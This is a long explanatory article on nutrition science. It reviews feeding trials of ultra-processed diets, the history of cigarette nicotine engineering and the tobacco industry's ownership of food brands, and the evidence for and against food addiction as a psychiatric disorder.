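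People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet (standard error 106). In two weeks, they gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Some of that difference was probably water, because the ultra-processed diet also led them to eat more salt, but body fat rose by 0.4 kg on it and fell by 0.3 kg on the other.

The average pleasantness ratings of the two diets differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 3.1. The data are consistent with a true difference of ten points, so the trial doesn't prove that people liked the diets equally. Still, it gives little reason to think that liking accounts for most of the 508 kcal.

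Protein may explain some of the extra eating. People ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, and the extra calories all came from carbohydrate and fat. The ultra-processed food had slightly less protein (14% of calories against 15.6%), so people may have eaten more of it to get the protein they needed. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half the difference in calories. In a later trial, *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate two equally palatable ultra-processed diets for 54 hours each. They ate 196 kcal a day less on the higher-protein diet, but still more than they burned.

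The effect may also fade. Intake on Hall's ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and Rutigliani and colleagues project that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks. Intake on the unprocessed diet also fell, by about 8 kcal each day, though that may be chance. If that decline is included, the gap would have closed in about three more weeks. Both projections assume that intake keeps falling at the same rate, and the gap was still 459 kcal a day in the final week of each diet.

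Once a week during the trial, each person spent a day in a sealed room that measured their energy use, and ate meals that the kitchen served on no other day. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 kcal and 2,627 kcal. Either some ultra-processed menus don't make people eat more, or a day in a sealed room changes how people eat.

### The trouble with the drinks

Hall's team tried to give the two diets the same energy density, or calories per gram. With drinks included, the ultra-processed meals had 1.02 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals had 1.03. But the ultra-processed meals had little fibre of their own, so the kitchen dissolved fibre supplements in drinks, and the weight of the drinks lowered the average. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals had 1.06.

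If a meal has 500 g of food at 2 kcal per gram, adding 500 g of a drink with almost no calories lowers the meal's average to about 1 kcal per gram, but the food itself still has 2 kcal per gram. Drinks do little to fill people up, so Hall and colleagues accept that the more calorie-dense solid food probably contributed to the extra eating.

In 2023, Fazzino, Hall and two colleagues reanalyzed the data meal by meal. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues report in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* that the analysis linked energy density, protein, eating rate and hyper-palatability to how many calories people ate. This gives some support for Fazzino's thresholds as predictors of intake. But the analysis can't cleanly separate the causes, because a food like a hot dog is dense, soft, fatty and salty at once, and nobody had varied these properties one at a time.

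### Four diets instead of two

Hall's next trial was an attempt to pull density and hyper-palatability apart. People ate each of four diets for a week, in random order. The diets had similar amounts of protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar and fibre. Hall, in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, a set of slides, gives the make-up of the meals:

| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Energy density without drinks |
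|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyper-palatable | 88% | 74% | 1.95 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyper-palatable | 80% | 56% | 1.90 kcal/g |
| Ultra-processed, less dense, less hyper-palatable | 81% | 55% | 1.01 kcal/g |

Hall presented interim results in London in 2024, when 18 of a planned 36 people had finished the trial. They had eaten about 1,000 kcal a day more on the energy-dense, more hyper-palatable diet than on the minimally processed one. His slide lists three other differences, of about 200, 630 and 170 kcal. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle, who received the slides from Hall, interprets the 630 kcal as the difference between the first and last of the three ultra-processed diets in the table (*Ultra-processed foods and calories*, 2024).

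The figures 200, 630 and 170 add up to 1,000, which suggests another reading. Each is probably the further drop in intake after one more change to the diet on which people ate most. Cutting hyper-palatable food would then reduce intake by 200 kcal, lowering the density would reduce it by a further 630, and switching to minimally processed food would reduce it by the last 170. Only the 630 kcal drop is statistically significant by the usual standard. On Nestle's reading, lowering the density would reduce intake by 430 kcal, still more than twice the reduction from cutting hyper-palatable food.

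People rated the four diets about equally pleasant and ate them at about the same speed, so the interim results point to density itself. They are less informative about hyper-palatability, because even the "low" menus got more than half their calories from hyper-palatable food, and a bigger cut might have had a larger effect.

All these figures are provisional. The trial ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, according to its registry entry, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. It was not among the nine published trials that Rutigliani and colleagues reviewed in June 2026.

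### Soft food and fast eating

People in Hall's first trial also ate the ultra-processed meals faster. Brunstrom and colleagues give the speeds as 48 kcal a minute against 31, a difference of 55%. In grams, the speeds were 37 and 30 a minute, a difference of 23%. The rest of the gap comes from the ultra-processed meals having more calories per gram, so measuring eating speed in calories partly counts that density a second time.

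Chewing less may lead people to eat more. In a 2024 Japanese trial, Hamano and colleagues found that people ate 813 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet and chewed less, as Nestle reports. Only nine men took part, for a week on each diet, and Rutigliani and colleagues note that the diets also differed in fibre, salt and water.

A Dutch trial called Restructure is a better test, because both its diets were about 95% ultra-processed. The same people spent two weeks on foods with textures that slowed their eating and two weeks on foods they could eat quickly, with a two-week break between (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*). According to Infobae's *Por qué algunos alimentos ultraprocesados pueden ser más perjudiciales que otros* (2026), they ate 369 kcal a day less on the firmer foods. NOVA's categories can't explain that difference, since the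 two diets were about equally ultra-processed.

Texture also doesn't match those categories consistently. Oosterlinck and Segers cite measurements in which people consumed fresh whole milk and orange juice, both unprocessed, at 230 to 240 kcal a minute, but a powdered vegetable soup, which is ultra-processed, at only 9 kcal a minute.

Ludwig favours a different explanation, in which refined starch and sugar digest quickly and leave people hungry sooner. He cites an experiment with two meals matched for calories, nutrients and sweetness. Four hours after the faster-digesting meal, people had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Fast digestion may matter for many foods, but it fits Hall's first trial poorly because, according to his slides, his team had matched the diets for glycaemic load, a measure of how much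 a diet raises blood sugar.

Researchers at Virginia Tech tested whether two weeks of eating ultra-processed food changes how much people eat afterwards. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on a diet that was 81% ultra-processed and two weeks on one with no ultra-processed food. The researchers gave them only the calories they needed and matched the diets on 22 characteristics, including energy density, according to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*. After each diet, participants ate as much as they liked from a breakfast buffet.

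Across the whole group, the earlier diet made no difference to how much participants ate. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed diet, but this was an exploratory comparison within a small sample and needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Why people ate so much fruit

Brunstrom and colleagues analyzed 1,680 meals from Hall's first trial, leaving out drinks and snacks, and found that people ate only 15% more calories, or 330 kcal a day, on the ultra-processed diet. Its solid food was denser in calories, so the difference would have been over 80% if people had eaten the same weight of food on both diets. Instead, they ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet, an extra 726 g a day, which made up for most of its lower density. Brunstrom and colleagues point out that slower eating can't explain why they ate more food by weight.

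They suggest that people choose food with some nutritional skill. In the unprocessed meals, fruit and vegetables supplied many of the vitamins and minerals, so people had to fill up on bulky food to get them, which left less room for calories. They call this "micronutrient deleveraging". In the ultra-processed meals, the same foods supplied both vitamins and calories. For example, the richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes.

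Their other explanation concerns the mix of fat and carbohydrate. Earlier experiments found that people value foods with about equal calories from each, such as croissants, more than equally caloric foods that are mostly one or the other, such as cheese or pretzels. Brunstrom and colleagues score the mix with a "blend index":

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is the share of calories from carbohydrate and fat that comes from carbohydrate. An equal mix has x = 0.5 and scores 1. A food with three-quarters of those calories from carbohydrate scores 0.5, and pure fat or pure carbohydrate scores 0. Ultra-processed lunches scored 0.82 on average and unprocessed ones 0.74. People ate more calories at meals with higher scores.

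A model using the blend index and a "fruit and vegetable score" predicts 289 of the 330 kcal. This is weaker evidence of nutritional skill than it seems, because the fruit and vegetable score is the share of a meal's calories from items with less than 1 kcal per gram. It measures low density, whatever people's reasons for choosing those items. Participants ate 99% of the blueberries and 25% of the side salad, which suggests taste at least as much as a search for vitamins. Jules Griffin of the Rowett Institute, quoted in Nutrition Insight's *Unprocessed diets lead to eating more foods but fewer calories*, suggests that the natural fibre in the unprocessed meals made people feel fuller. Brunstrom and colleagues say that their analysis provides no direct evidence about mechanisms.

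### Choosing a food and eating more of it

Ludwig quotes a review by Ivan de Araujo and colleagues, which concludes that "palatability affects what one eats but does not reflect how much one eats". Valicente and colleagues report that palatability accounts for less than 5% of the variation in calorie intake, which they attribute to most of the food supply already being highly palatable. If nearly everything people eat tastes good, differences in taste can't explain much of the variation in intake, even if people would eat far less of something they disliked. Oosterlinck and Segers, however, cite single-meal experiments in which people ate more as palatability increased.

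Liking may have affected the results of the UPDATE trial in Britain, which gave 55 overweight or obese adults two diets for eight weeks each. Both diets followed government healthy-eating advice. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that participants lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that participants found the minimally processed food less appealing, and that the difference in weight loss appeared only in the first period. They also stress that participants lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, and that no trial outside a hospital has found people gaining weight on one.

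In feeding trials, some ultra-processed diets made people eat several hundred kcal more a day for at least a week or two. Energy density and soft texture explain this better than how much people liked the food, though hyper-palatable recipes may add to the effect. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts for months.

Liking could still lead to overeating indirectly, by influencing which foods people buy. The trials didn't test this, because Hall and his colleagues chose the menus. Shoppers choose for themselves, and the clearest effect of liking is on what people choose. If firms' best-liked products also tend to be soft and calorie-dense, people will buy them for the taste and eat more calories as a result, even if they enjoy those meals no more than others.

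## How were cigarettes engineered around nicotine, and what passed from tobacco to food?

Unlike most foods, cigarettes contain an addictive drug, nicotine. Over the twentieth century, cigarette makers learned to control how much nicotine smokers got and how comfortably they could inhale it. In the 1980s, two of the largest, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, bought leading American food companies. Researchers disagree about how much the companies applied what they knew about cigarettes to food.

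### Seconds from puff to brain

Nicotine is a bitter compound that tobacco plants produce to defend themselves against animals that eat them. It fits receptors that normally respond to acetylcholine, one of the body's signalling chemicals. Some of these receptors sit on dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and when nicotine binds to them, the neurons fire faster and release more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. According to *Nicotine and neuronal nicotinic acetylcholine receptors*, this response disappears in mice that lack the receptor's β2 subunit.

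Scans show a similar response in people. *Nicotine Patch Alters Patterns of Cigarette Smoking-Induced Dopamine Release* describes 35 smokers who each smoked a cigarette inside a PET scanner. They released dopamine in the striatum, the larger region that includes the nucleus accumbens, and the release covered more of the striatum in the more dependent smokers.

In psychology, a *reinforcer* is anything that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. Reinforcers generally work better the sooner they arrive. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* puts the time inhaled nicotine takes to travel from the lungs to the brain at 10 to 20 seconds, so a smoker gets a separate small reward within seconds of each puff. According to the same review, people are less likely to abuse smokeless tobacco because its nicotine takes about 30 minutes to reach its highest level in the blood.

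According to *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026), the pleasurable effects of nicotine start within seconds, peak within minutes and soon fade. As the body clears the nicotine, a regular smoker may become irritable and tired, and another cigarette relieves this. Part of the reward is therefore relief from discomfort that earlier cigarettes caused.

Human evolution did not prepare people for nicotine doses this large. Tomatoes and aubergines contain at most about 100 nanograms of nicotine per gram, while many tobacco varieties contain over 7 milligrams per gram, or 70,000 times as much. Gearhardt and colleagues suggest that a mild response to such traces may once have helped foragers return to nutritious plants. They don't test this idea, and nicotine may fit the receptor by accident.

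The more than 4,000 other chemicals in cigarette smoke may also add to the pleasure of smoking. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* cautions that nicotine's share of that pleasure is hard to establish, because researchers can't easily let people inject themselves with nicotine the way they let rats.

### Controlling the dose

Too little nicotine has no effect on smokers, and too much makes them feel sick and dizzy. Gearhardt and colleagues report that most modern cigarettes stay between 1% and 2% nicotine by weight. The nicotine content of tobacco leaf varies between plants and harvests, so manufacturers blend several kinds of leaf to hit that range.

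Cigarette manufacturers also use reconstituted tobacco, or "recon". They grind leaf scraps to a pulp, mix in binders and additives, and roll the mixture into sheets that can be cut. Recon reduces waste and gives manufacturers a uniform material with the nicotine, flavour and burning speed they choose. They can further control how many puffs a cigarette yields by adjusting the paper and how tightly the tobacco is packed.

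In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigated whether cigarette companies deliberately controlled nicotine levels. Its commissioner, David Kessler, told Congress that the manufacturer Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about 6% nicotine, roughly twice the usual level, and had used the leaf in some brands. The company called Y-1 a blending tool. High-nicotine leaf lets a manufacturer reduce the tar in a cigarette while maintaining the nicotine.

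The FDA concluded in 1996 that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, but it did not overturn the FDA's findings about design. In 2006 the federal judge in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering case against the main manufacturers, found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction while publicly denying it. This finding is stronger evidence than a critic's selection of memos because the companies could call witnesses and dispute the documents at trial.

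Other ingredients make smoke easier to inhale. Manufacturers have long added sugar, cocoa and liquorice to cover its bitterness. Menthol soothes the throat, so people can inhale more deeply and get more nicotine. Gearhardt and colleagues add that menthol smokers find it harder to quit. That is a correlation, though, and menthol smokers may differ from other smokers in income, age or the advertising they saw.

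### The dispute over ammonia

Ammonia is the most disputed additive. Most nicotine in smoke carries an extra proton, which makes it less volatile and slows its passage through cell membranes. Ammonia is alkaline and can remove the proton, leaving *free-base* nicotine. In theory, this form gets into the blood faster.

*Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke* traces the use of ammonia in cigarettes to Philip Morris, whose engineers were trying to make a sturdier sheet of reconstituted tobacco. Marlboro's market share rose suddenly in the 1960s, at about the time the company adopted what the industry called ammonia technology. Rival firms analysed Marlboro and concluded that ammonia had made its smoke more alkaline.

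The rivals' interest shows what they believed about why Marlboro sold, but they may have been wrong, since the brand was also running its cowboy advertisements in those years. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* reports a direct test in which volunteers smoked cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia in the tobacco. Researchers found no difference in the nicotine in their blood.

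After that study, some researchers came to regard ammonia technology as obsolete. But none of the cigarettes in the study had very low ammonia levels. If a small amount already produces most of the effect, comparing medium and high levels would miss it. There may also have been little room for improvement, because the lungs absorb inhaled nicotine so quickly in any form. We think the human evidence counts against a large effect over the range tested, but doesn't show what happens when a manufacturer adds ammonia to tobacco that has almost none.

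Philip Morris made the question harder to settle by leaving its measurements of ammonia in smoke out of the published report on Project MIX, a series of toxicity tests it ran on cigarette additives in the 1990s. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* shows this using documents from lawsuits. Two of the three groups of additives had raised ammonia. But the additives had also increased the total amount of particles in the smoke, and ammonia per unit of particles mostly went down. The omission is good evidence that the company withheld relevant data, but it doesn't show how much nicotine smokers absorbed.

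### Light cigarettes and the smoking machine

From the 1950s, manufacturers responded to fears about cancer with filters, and later with "light" and "low-tar" cigarettes. A light cigarette had to produce low readings on a machine that measured tar and nicotine, yet still satisfy smokers who wanted their usual dose.

In the US Federal Trade Commission's standard test, a machine drew a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter so that every puff pulled in air along with the smoke. The machine left the holes open and drew the same puff however weak the smoke was. Smokers often covered some of the holes with their lips or fingers, and they could draw harder or take more puffs.

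Suppose an ordinary cigarette has an official reading of 1 milligram of nicotine. The manufacturer adds holes that make half of each puff air, and the reading falls to 0.5. A smoker covers enough holes to reduce the air to a third of each puff, and takes puffs that are 50% larger. The smoker then gets 1 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 milligram, the same as before, although the official reading is 0.5.

A cigarette contains much more nicotine than the smoker absorbs. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* reports that a cigarette usually contains 10 to 14 milligrams, of which the smoker absorbs 1 to 1.5. *Biological basis of tobacco addiction* gives a range of 0.4 to 1.6 milligrams absorbed per cigarette, depending partly on how smokers adjust their own dose.

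Researchers call this adjustment *compensation*. They measure it using cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. If one brand's machine reading is half another's but its smokers take in only a tenth less nicotine, they have made up four-fifths of the difference. In 2001, Martin Jarvis and colleagues published a survey of about 2,000 English smokers. People who smoked the brands with the lowest readings took in nearly as much nicotine per cigarette as people who smoked the brands with the highest, so compensation was almost complete.

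Surveys have a weakness because smokers choose their own brands, and those who chose light cigarettes may have been more dependent to begin with. Experiments that assign smokers to a weaker brand avoid this problem, and they have generally found that smokers make up for much of the reduction in nicotine but not all of it.

The machine reading failed as a proxy much as the rat tails in Hanoi did. It was a fair guide to a smoker's dose while cigarettes differed mainly in their tobacco. Once manufacturers could lower the reading with holes that smokers' fingers would cover, it was a poor measure of what smokers inhaled. The 2006 ruling also found that the companies knew about compensation and still promoted these brands as less harmful.

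### Nicotine salts and pouches

Vapes and nicotine pouches deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, so their makers face different limits. Vapes are limited by harshness because free-base nicotine stings the throat, and few people could comfortably inhale a strong solution of it. Manufacturers add organic acids, which turn the nicotine into a salt. Gearhardt and colleagues report that this makes the vapour less harsh and raises the amount of nicotine in the blood.

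This is the reverse of the ammonia theory, in which makers use an alkali to produce more of the free-base form. A user can't absorb nicotine from vapour that is too unpleasant to inhale, whichever form crosses a membrane faster. A pouch sits between the lip and gum, so harshness in the lungs doesn't matter and the nicotine has to pass through the lining of the mouth. Pouch makers therefore commonly use alkaline ingredients, which favour the free-base form.

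In January 2025 the FDA authorized the sale of 20 Zyn nicotine pouches, and in July 2025 it authorized Juul's vaping device with tobacco and menthol refills. The agency judged that the likely benefit to adults who switch from cigarettes outweighed the risk that young people would start using the products. But Gearhardt and colleagues (2026) describe vapes and pouches as successors to light cigarettes, and say companies present them as cleaner or safer despite limited evidence on long-term health.

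Nicotine pouches differ from light cigarettes because they produce no smoke. Smokers who compensated for light cigarettes got tar along with the nicotine, whereas someone who compensates for a weak pouch by using two gets more nicotine without any tar. That person may be much safer than a smoker but just as dependent. The long-term risks are still uncertain because people have not used pouches for long enough.

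### What Philip Morris brought to Lunchables

Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985 and later merged it with Kraft. Lunchables, a tray of crackers, processed meat and cheese for children, was then in development. In *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (2026), Laura Schmidt, a health policy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, traced its design through internal company documents disclosed in lawsuits. She concludes that Philip Morris bought food companies largely to share research between them and its cigarette business.

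The company set up the Technical Synergies Committee for this purpose, bringing together product developers from its tobacco, alcohol and food subsidiaries (Nautilus, *How Big Tobacco Marketing Made It into Our Lunch Boxes*, 2026). Geoffrey Bible, who became head of Kraft General Foods in 1990, told a research symposium that year that cigarettes might have little to do with cheese or mayonnaise, but that methods for uncovering customers' unspoken needs could work for both.

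Product testing for Lunchables followed that approach. According to KQED's *Here’s How Philip Morris Designed Lunchables to Hook Generations of Kids*, researchers watched children handle 17 prototypes and concluded that the children wanted to feel in control. The separate compartments let them stack the food as they liked. For mothers who felt guilty about buying a packaged lunch, the designers added a clear window and a yellow band that made the box look like a present. The Examination's *A researcher explains how Big Tobacco engineered Lunchables to target kids* (2026) puts first-year sales at $200 million.

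The most direct technical link between tobacco and food concerns low-fat meat. Nautilus reports that the committee proposed removing fat from the meat with a chemical process developed to decaffeinate coffee and strip nicotine from tobacco. This made the meat taste worse, so Philip Morris sent in flavour scientists from its nicotine research centre in Germany, who had worked on replacing the taste tobacco loses when its nicotine is removed. Colliver's *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* adds that the company ran taste tests with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

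Schmidt concludes from the documents that the "core technology" for optimizing nicotine's addictive properties passed into ultra-processed food, as she told NPR in *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods*. The documents support a transfer of staff, equipment and methods. They give less support to a transfer of addictiveness, because the flavour scientists in the low-fat project were trying to restore a taste that the process had removed. An EEG recording can help a developer compare two flavours, but it doesn't show that either is addictive. One of the processes was also used on coffee, which makes it a poor example of cigarette technology.

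Chuck Dinerstein of the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, interprets the same history differently. In *When Preservation Becomes Persuasion*, he argues that the tobacco industry's most damaging files showed companies hiding harm, whereas the Lunchables files show companies studying what customers wanted and supplying it. He also points out that packaged food has to last for weeks in storage and loses freshness and aroma as a result, so developers have an ordinary reason to add flavour.

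Dinerstein is right about the difference in the files, but a company can exploit a weakness without concealing anything. A better reason for doubt is that food companies were already optimizing for pleasure without tobacco money, as in Moskowitz's work on spaghetti sauce for Campbell's, which no tobacco company owned. One company's documents can show what it did, but testing whether Lunchables would have turned out differently under another owner would require comparing many products from tobacco-owned and other food companies.

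### Were tobacco-owned foods different?

Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, compared 105 tobacco-owned foods with 587 others between 1988 and 2001. They used industry documents to identify the tobacco-owned brands and US Department of Agriculture data to determine what the foods contained. They then applied Fazzino's thresholds for hyper-palatable food, which the previous section describes.

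Tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely than other foods to qualify on fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to qualify on carbohydrate and sodium. These are relative differences, so if 10% of other foods had passed the carbohydrate-and-sodium test, 18% of tobacco-owned foods would have passed. Fazzino and colleagues call this pattern selective dissemination.

That phrase suggests a deliberate choice, which the data can't show. "The question about their intent — we can't really say from this data," Fazzino said in KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food*. Fortune (2023) reports that the study suggests the new owners may have reformulated products. But the comparison begins in 1988, after tobacco companies had bought some of these businesses, so it doesn't include those businesses' recipes from before the purchases.

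The tobacco companies may simply have bought businesses whose foods already qualified. Nabisco was selling Ritz crackers decades before R.J. Reynolds acquired it, and crackers are a typical carbohydrate-and-sodium food. Popular salty snacks would attract an investor looking for reliable profits. The best test would track each food's recipe from before a tobacco company bought the brand until after it sold it, and compare it with the recipes of similar foods whose brands never changed owners.

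By 2018, former tobacco ownership no longer made a difference. More than 57% of foods met the fat-and-sodium thresholds and more than 17% met the carbohydrate-and-sodium thresholds, regardless of who had owned the brand. Fenster, in *US Tobacco Companies & Hyper-Palatable Foods*, quotes the study's explanation that competitors saw how well the tobacco-owned brands sold and began making similar foods.

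That is plausible, but firms that each keep whatever sells best could reach similar recipes without copying anyone. Tobacco companies may have sped this up with money and skilled researchers. The 2018 figures suggest that food companies could continue without them.

### Where cigarettes and food differ

Gearhardt and colleagues argue that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with fruit or vegetables, because manufacturers of both tune the dose of a reinforcer, speed up its delivery and keep the effect short. They cite a television interview in which Dawn Streich, a designer at the large flavour company Givaudan, said she wanted "a finish that doesn't linger too much so that you want more of it."

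Her remark is unusually clear evidence that some designers intend a short-lived flavour. The wider comparison between cigarettes and food is weaker, partly because the researchers started with a list of strategies from the history of cigarettes and then looked for food examples of each. Almost any popular, convenient product would match several items on such a list. The paper is also a conceptual analysis, so it does not measure how many foods match or how closely.

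Their dopamine figures also need care. They report that in animals, nicotine raises dopamine by about 150 to 250% above baseline and sugar by about 150%. For fat taken by mouth, they first give 120 to 140% *of* baseline, which is a rise of only 20 to 40%. Later they compare 120 to 150% for fat alone with a rise of 300% for fat and carbohydrate together, as if the figures were on the same scale. Even if good measurements showed that nicotine and food raise dopamine equally, this would show only that both are rewarding, since the dopamine system also responds to water and sex.

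Nicotine also has to stay within a narrow dose range, while people enjoy sugar at about 10% in a soft drink and at 99% in hard candy. Nicotine is a single drug, but researchers have not found one ingredient that explains why people overeat. The feeding trials point more to energy density and texture.

*Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy*, a 2026 article that Gearhardt co-wrote, accepts that cigarettes and ultra-processed foods are not identical products. It argues that they are similar because companies design both for repeated use and then stress personal responsibility. The article also discloses that Gearhardt has consulted for law firms on ultra-processed food. Courts may soon have to examine the comparison. Ludwig notes that San Francisco's city attorney sued several food companies in December 2025 in a case modelled on those against tobacco companies.

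For consumers, the most important difference between tobacco and food is that nobody needs nicotine. Manufacturers can remove almost all of it from tobacco, and smokers can give it up for good. People who overeat still have to eat several times a day, and they usually buy their food from shops that sell the foods they find hardest to resist.

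## Is food addiction a real disorder?

Some people find certain foods so hard to resist that they call themselves addicted. Psychiatry's two main manuals don't recognize food addiction as a disorder, yet about one adult in seven meets the threshold on the questionnaire researchers use to measure it. Researchers disagree about whether these people depend on the food itself, have a problem with eating in general, or have disorders that doctors already treat under other names.

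### What a diagnosis requires

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, describes a mental disorder as a set of symptoms that reflects an underlying dysfunction and usually causes significant distress or disability. People who propose a new disorder must also show that clinicians can identify it reliably and that it differs from disorders already in the manual.

For drugs, DSM-5 has a diagnosis called substance use disorder, with 11 criteria. Four concern loss of control: taking more than intended, failing to cut down, spending a lot of time on the substance, and craving it. Three concern social harm: neglecting duties, continuing despite trouble with other people, and giving up other activities. Two concern risk: using the substance in dangerous situations, and continuing despite damage to health. The last two are tolerance, which means needing more for the same effect, and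 withdrawal. People have the disorder if they meet at least two criteria within a year and their use causes significant impairment or distress.

Food addiction appears neither in DSM-5 nor in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. In 2021 a group of clinicians and researchers asked the WHO to add "harmful use of foods". Its scientific advisers refused, partly because they feared the label would cause confusion in clinics and public policy. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Terms Used To Describe Foods*, McCausland, Gearhardt and colleagues (2025) say there is also no diagnosis because researchers still have to identify which foods are involved.

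### Turning drug criteria into questions

In 2009 the psychologist Ashley Gearhardt and colleagues created the Yale Food Addiction Scale by rewriting the criteria for drug dependence as questions about food. They updated it in 2016 to match DSM-5. According to Oliveira, Bestetti and colleagues (2025) in *Questioning the validity of food addiction*, the full version has 35 statements, which people answer on a scale from 0 ("never") to 7 ("every day"), and a shorter version has 13, one for each criterion and two about distress and impairment. For example, *Eating Causes Clinically Significant Distress* matches the statement "I ate to the point where I felt physically ill" with the criterion of taking more than intended.

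An answer counts as a symptom only if it reaches a set frequency, which differs between questions. Suppose a woman called Anna fills in the short version:

| Criterion | What the question asks about | Anna's answer | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than intended | Eating until ill | Less than monthly | No |
| Failing to cut down | Trying and failing to eat less of certain foods | Every day | Yes |
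| Time spent | Feeling sluggish from overeating | Less than monthly | No |
| Craving | Urges that crowd out other thoughts | 4–6 times a week | Yes |
| Neglected duties | Overeating that interferes with family or chores | Never | No |
| Social problems | Friends or family worrying about her overeating | Never | No |
| Activities given up | Avoiding events for fear of overeating | Never | No |
| Dangerous use | Being distracted by eating and at risk of injury | Never | No |
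| Use despite harm | Eating the same way despite emotional problems | 4–6 times a week | Yes |
| Tolerance | Getting less enjoyment from the same amount | Never | No |
| Withdrawal | Eating certain foods to relieve the effects of missing them | Never | No |
| Distress | Eating that causes a lot of distress | 4–6 times a week | Yes |
| Impairment | Significant problems in life because of food | Never | No |

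Anna has three symptoms as well as distress, so she meets the scale's criteria for mild food addiction. Four or five symptoms would make it moderate, and six or more severe. No one qualifies without distress or impairment, even with all 11 symptoms.

Her answers don't show how much she eats. A woman who eats several packets of biscuits a day could give the same answers as one who eats two biscuits and feels terrible about it.

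### How many people meet the threshold?

*Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction* (Gearhardt, 2023) draws on reviews of 281 studies from 36 countries. In the pooled results, 14% of adults and 12% of children were above the threshold for food addiction. The share was 32% among obese people having weight-loss surgery and over 50% among people with binge eating disorder, who repeatedly eat unusually large amounts and feel unable to stop.

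According to the University of Michigan's *Many older adults—especially Gen X women—show signs of addiction to ultraprocessed foods*, 21% of American women and 10% of men in their 50s and early 60s met the threshold for addiction to ultra-processed food, compared with 12% of women and 4% of men aged 65 to 80. The younger group grew up with more ultra-processed food, which may explain the difference, but a single survey can't separate the effects of upbringing and age. *Food addiction and its associations with mental and physical health* (2025) found a lower rate of food addiction in a large Brazilian city than other studies had reported elsewhere.

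Gearhardt notes that 14% is also the estimated rate of alcohol addiction in adults. But the food addiction figures come from versions of a single questionnaire, so even 281 studies using it can't establish that it measures addiction.

### The case for recognizing it

Gearhardt argues that ultra-processed foods deliver an unusual combination of refined carbohydrate and fat. Per 100 g, apple has 55 kcal from carbohydrate and 1.5 kcal from fat, salmon has fat but no carbohydrate, and a chocolate bar has 237 kcal from carbohydrate and 266 kcal from fat. Almonds contain both, but they get about five times as many calories from fat as from carbohydrate, and much of that fat stays inside cell walls after chewing. Gearhardt suggests that the brain's reward system responds more strongly to the two nutrients together than to either alone, and that soft processed foods deliver them faster.

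In a June 2024 survey, 1,664 American adults each rated 99 foods by how problematic they found them. "Nutritional Characteristics of Foods with Addictive Potential" (American Journal of Public Health, 2026) reports the analysis. *Big Tobacco Engineered Ultra-Processed Food, Creating Harmful and Addictive Products* (Cullinan, 2026) lists the five foods rated most problematic as pepperoni pizza, chocolate chip cookies, French fries, glazed doughnuts and plain potato chips.

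Celery, beans, Greek yogurt and green peppers ranked near the bottom in a survey of 297 foods, according to G4Food's *De ce unele alimente ultraprocesate ne pot face dependenți*. The researchers used machine learning to find what the highly rated foods had in common, and carbohydrate, glycaemic load, energy density and fat stood out. Over 90% of the foods in the highest-rated category were ultra-processed, but so were almost three-quarters of all the foods in the survey.

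mindbodygreen's *Why Are Some Foods So Hard To Resist?* reports a follow-up analysis of the same adults. People who met the scale's threshold rated ultra-processed foods at 41.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 30.7 among people without symptoms, a difference of 10.6 points. For minimally processed foods the averages were 21.0 and 17.9, a difference of only 3.1. So people above the threshold mostly have trouble with particular foods, as one would expect if the food itself matters.

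However, these ratings measure how people feel about foods, not what they eat. People may also rate a doughnut as more of a problem if they believe ultra-processed food is addictive, as about 70% of Americans said they did in polling published in the same issue of the journal.

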